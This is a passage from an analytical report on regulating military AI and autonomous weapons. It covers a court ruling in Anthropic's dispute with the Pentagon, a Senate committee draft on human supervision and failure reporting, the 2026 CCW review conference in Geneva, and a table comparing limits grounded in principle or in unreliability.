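The appeals ruling could also discourage honest warnings. It rests on a broad reading of the 2018 law that may make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint about uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). If a company risks exclusion by saying that its model is not ready for a task, it has a reason to say so quietly or not at all, even though the armed forces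 need that information.

### The Senate committee's draft

A legislature can bind every supplier and every commander at once. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that includes rules for autonomous weapons and military AI, according to the Arms Control Association. The rules largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted them into the main text. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so the committee wants more learning systems in service, under rules.

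The draft keeps the directive's phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment and adds practical requirements:

- Operators must be able to supervise a system and receive enough data to monitor it.
- They must be able to intervene or stop it, and fail-safe mechanisms must let them take manual control.
- The system must keep records of its target selection data and logic.
- Testers must check that it works as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries".
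- The Pentagon must keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

Some of these requirements are harder to meet than they look. A drone in a jammed area can't receive an order to stop, so a strict reading of the second requirement would rule out the learned guidance that Ukraine finds most useful. Under a looser reading, a drone might qualify if it breaks off by itself when something unexpected appears in its camera's view. Records would also be incomplete. A weapon can store the image, score, threshold and model version, but nobody can read the "logic" of a trained network from its weights. The stored image would still let investigators see that the lorry had a red crescent on its side.

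The register could do the most good. The services now have few reasons to share their failures, and a near miss that harms nobody is easy to forget. Once an error is in the register, a commander who deploys the same version of the model can't easily claim ignorance. Outsiders would benefit only if the Pentagon released at least the totals.

The draft would also write the existing senior review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it by rewriting its own directive. If Congress enacted the draft's rules, a contract for "any lawful use" would not cover anything the rules forbid, no matter which company supplied the model. That would address much of the complaint that a private firm was setting policy.

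These rules are based mainly on concern about unreliability, since they allow a weapon that passes the tests to enter service. But the draft doesn't define what counts as passing. It calls for systems robust enough to "minimize failures", which sounds stricter than the directive's "acceptable levels" but is no easier to measure. It also assigns the testing to the same office whose budget the Pentagon has asked to cut by two-thirds.

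The draft makes an exception for nuclear weapons. It would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate one, and no test could lift the ban. Unreliability may be part of the reason, because a single error could kill millions, but nobody proposes to allow such a system after enough good trials. Members of both parties sought a similar ban in 2023, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The draft does not cover AI that helps choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill. The draft is also less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals, so it would be a poor substitute for Anthropic's second exclusion.

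A committee's draft is not binding. The House of Representatives writes its own version of the defence bill, negotiators merge the two, and a requirement can be removed or weakened at any stage before the president signs. European legislators have mostly not addressed the matter, and the European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### The talks in Geneva

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. A 1995 protocol banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely, and campaigners often cite it as a model. States held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016, then set up a formal group that first met in 2017.

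In 2019 the governments in the treaty talks on autonomous weapons adopted eleven guiding principles. These affirm that the law of war applies fully to such weapons, that people remain responsible for using them, that designers should assess and reduce risks, and that the talks should not hold back peaceful uses of the technology. The principles forbid no weapon, bind no state and set no standard of reliability, so governments that wanted a ban and governments that wanted to build the weapons could both accept them.

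The CCW works by consensus, so a single government can block what all the others want. The UN General Assembly votes by majority, and in December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. The resolution, which is not binding, called for more consultations. Assembly votes can therefore show how many states want rules, but the countries with the most advanced weapons can still block a treaty in the CCW.

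Jurist reports that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, did not open treaty negotiations because powers including the United States and Russia opposed them. The 128 member states instead gave the group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The experts will then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

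| Who | Position at the conference |
|---|---|
| United States | Preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions |
| Russia | Held that existing law already governs these weapons, and raised procedural objections |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Led the push for a binding protocol |
| 98 states, by Stop Killer Robots' count | Supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one |
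| Red Cross | Regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules |

The count of 98 includes some governments that would only discuss a treaty as well as those that want one, so it overstates support for any particular text. However, most participating governments held that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. Russia responded in a 2024 paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

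Russia and the United States have a reasonable point that existing law is demanding. A commander who sends a drone that cannot recognise ambulances over a road that ambulances use may already be breaching the duty to take precautions. But each government judges its own weapons under this law, mostly in secret, and the law does not specify how many errors are too many. A new instrument could address these gaps without banning anything, for instance by requiring states to test learned components in the conditions where they will use them, or to publish how they carry out legal reviews.

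The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". Stop Killer Robots considered it a diluted mandate that would delay a ban on weapons that target people. In support of Thöni's view, the group will now draft a text for an instrument. But a single objection can block that text, which gives the drafters a reason to write something the United States and Russia would already accept.

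The states that want more could negotiate their own treaty outside the CCW, as others did when its talks on landmines and cluster munitions fell short. Those treaties opened for signature in 1997 and 2008, but the major military powers stayed out of both. The landmine ban was founded on principle, yet after years as members, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave it because their governments thought Russia might invade.

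### What would lift each limit

| Limit | Main ground | Test that would lift it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's pledge on weapons | Principle | None | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| Anthropic's exclusion of autonomous weapons | Unreliability | None stated, though it offered joint research | Pentagon has excluded Claude, and the case continues |
| Anthropic's exclusion of mass surveillance of Americans | Principle | None | As above |
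| OpenAI's term on autonomous weapons | Existing law and policy | None | Part of its 2026 contract |
| Senate draft on autonomous weapons | Unreliability | Realistic trials, with no pass mark | Committee draft |
| Senate draft on nuclear launch | Principle, and the scale of an error | None | Committee draft |
| Geneva principles of 2019 | Existing law and human responsibility | None | Adopted, not binding |
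| Red Cross ban on unpredictable weapons | Unreliability | People can "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain the effects | Proposal |
| Red Cross ban on targeting people | Mostly principle | None | Proposal |

Unlike limits based on principle, those based on unreliability need a test, but none of them includes a numerical threshold. Directive 3000.09 makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of reliability. The under secretary in early 2026 was Emil Michael, who spent three months exchanging drafts with Amodei. If the two had agreed on an acceptable error rate and on who would measure it, Anthropic would have had a condition for dropping its first exclusion, and the Pentagon would have had a standard to apply to every other supplier.
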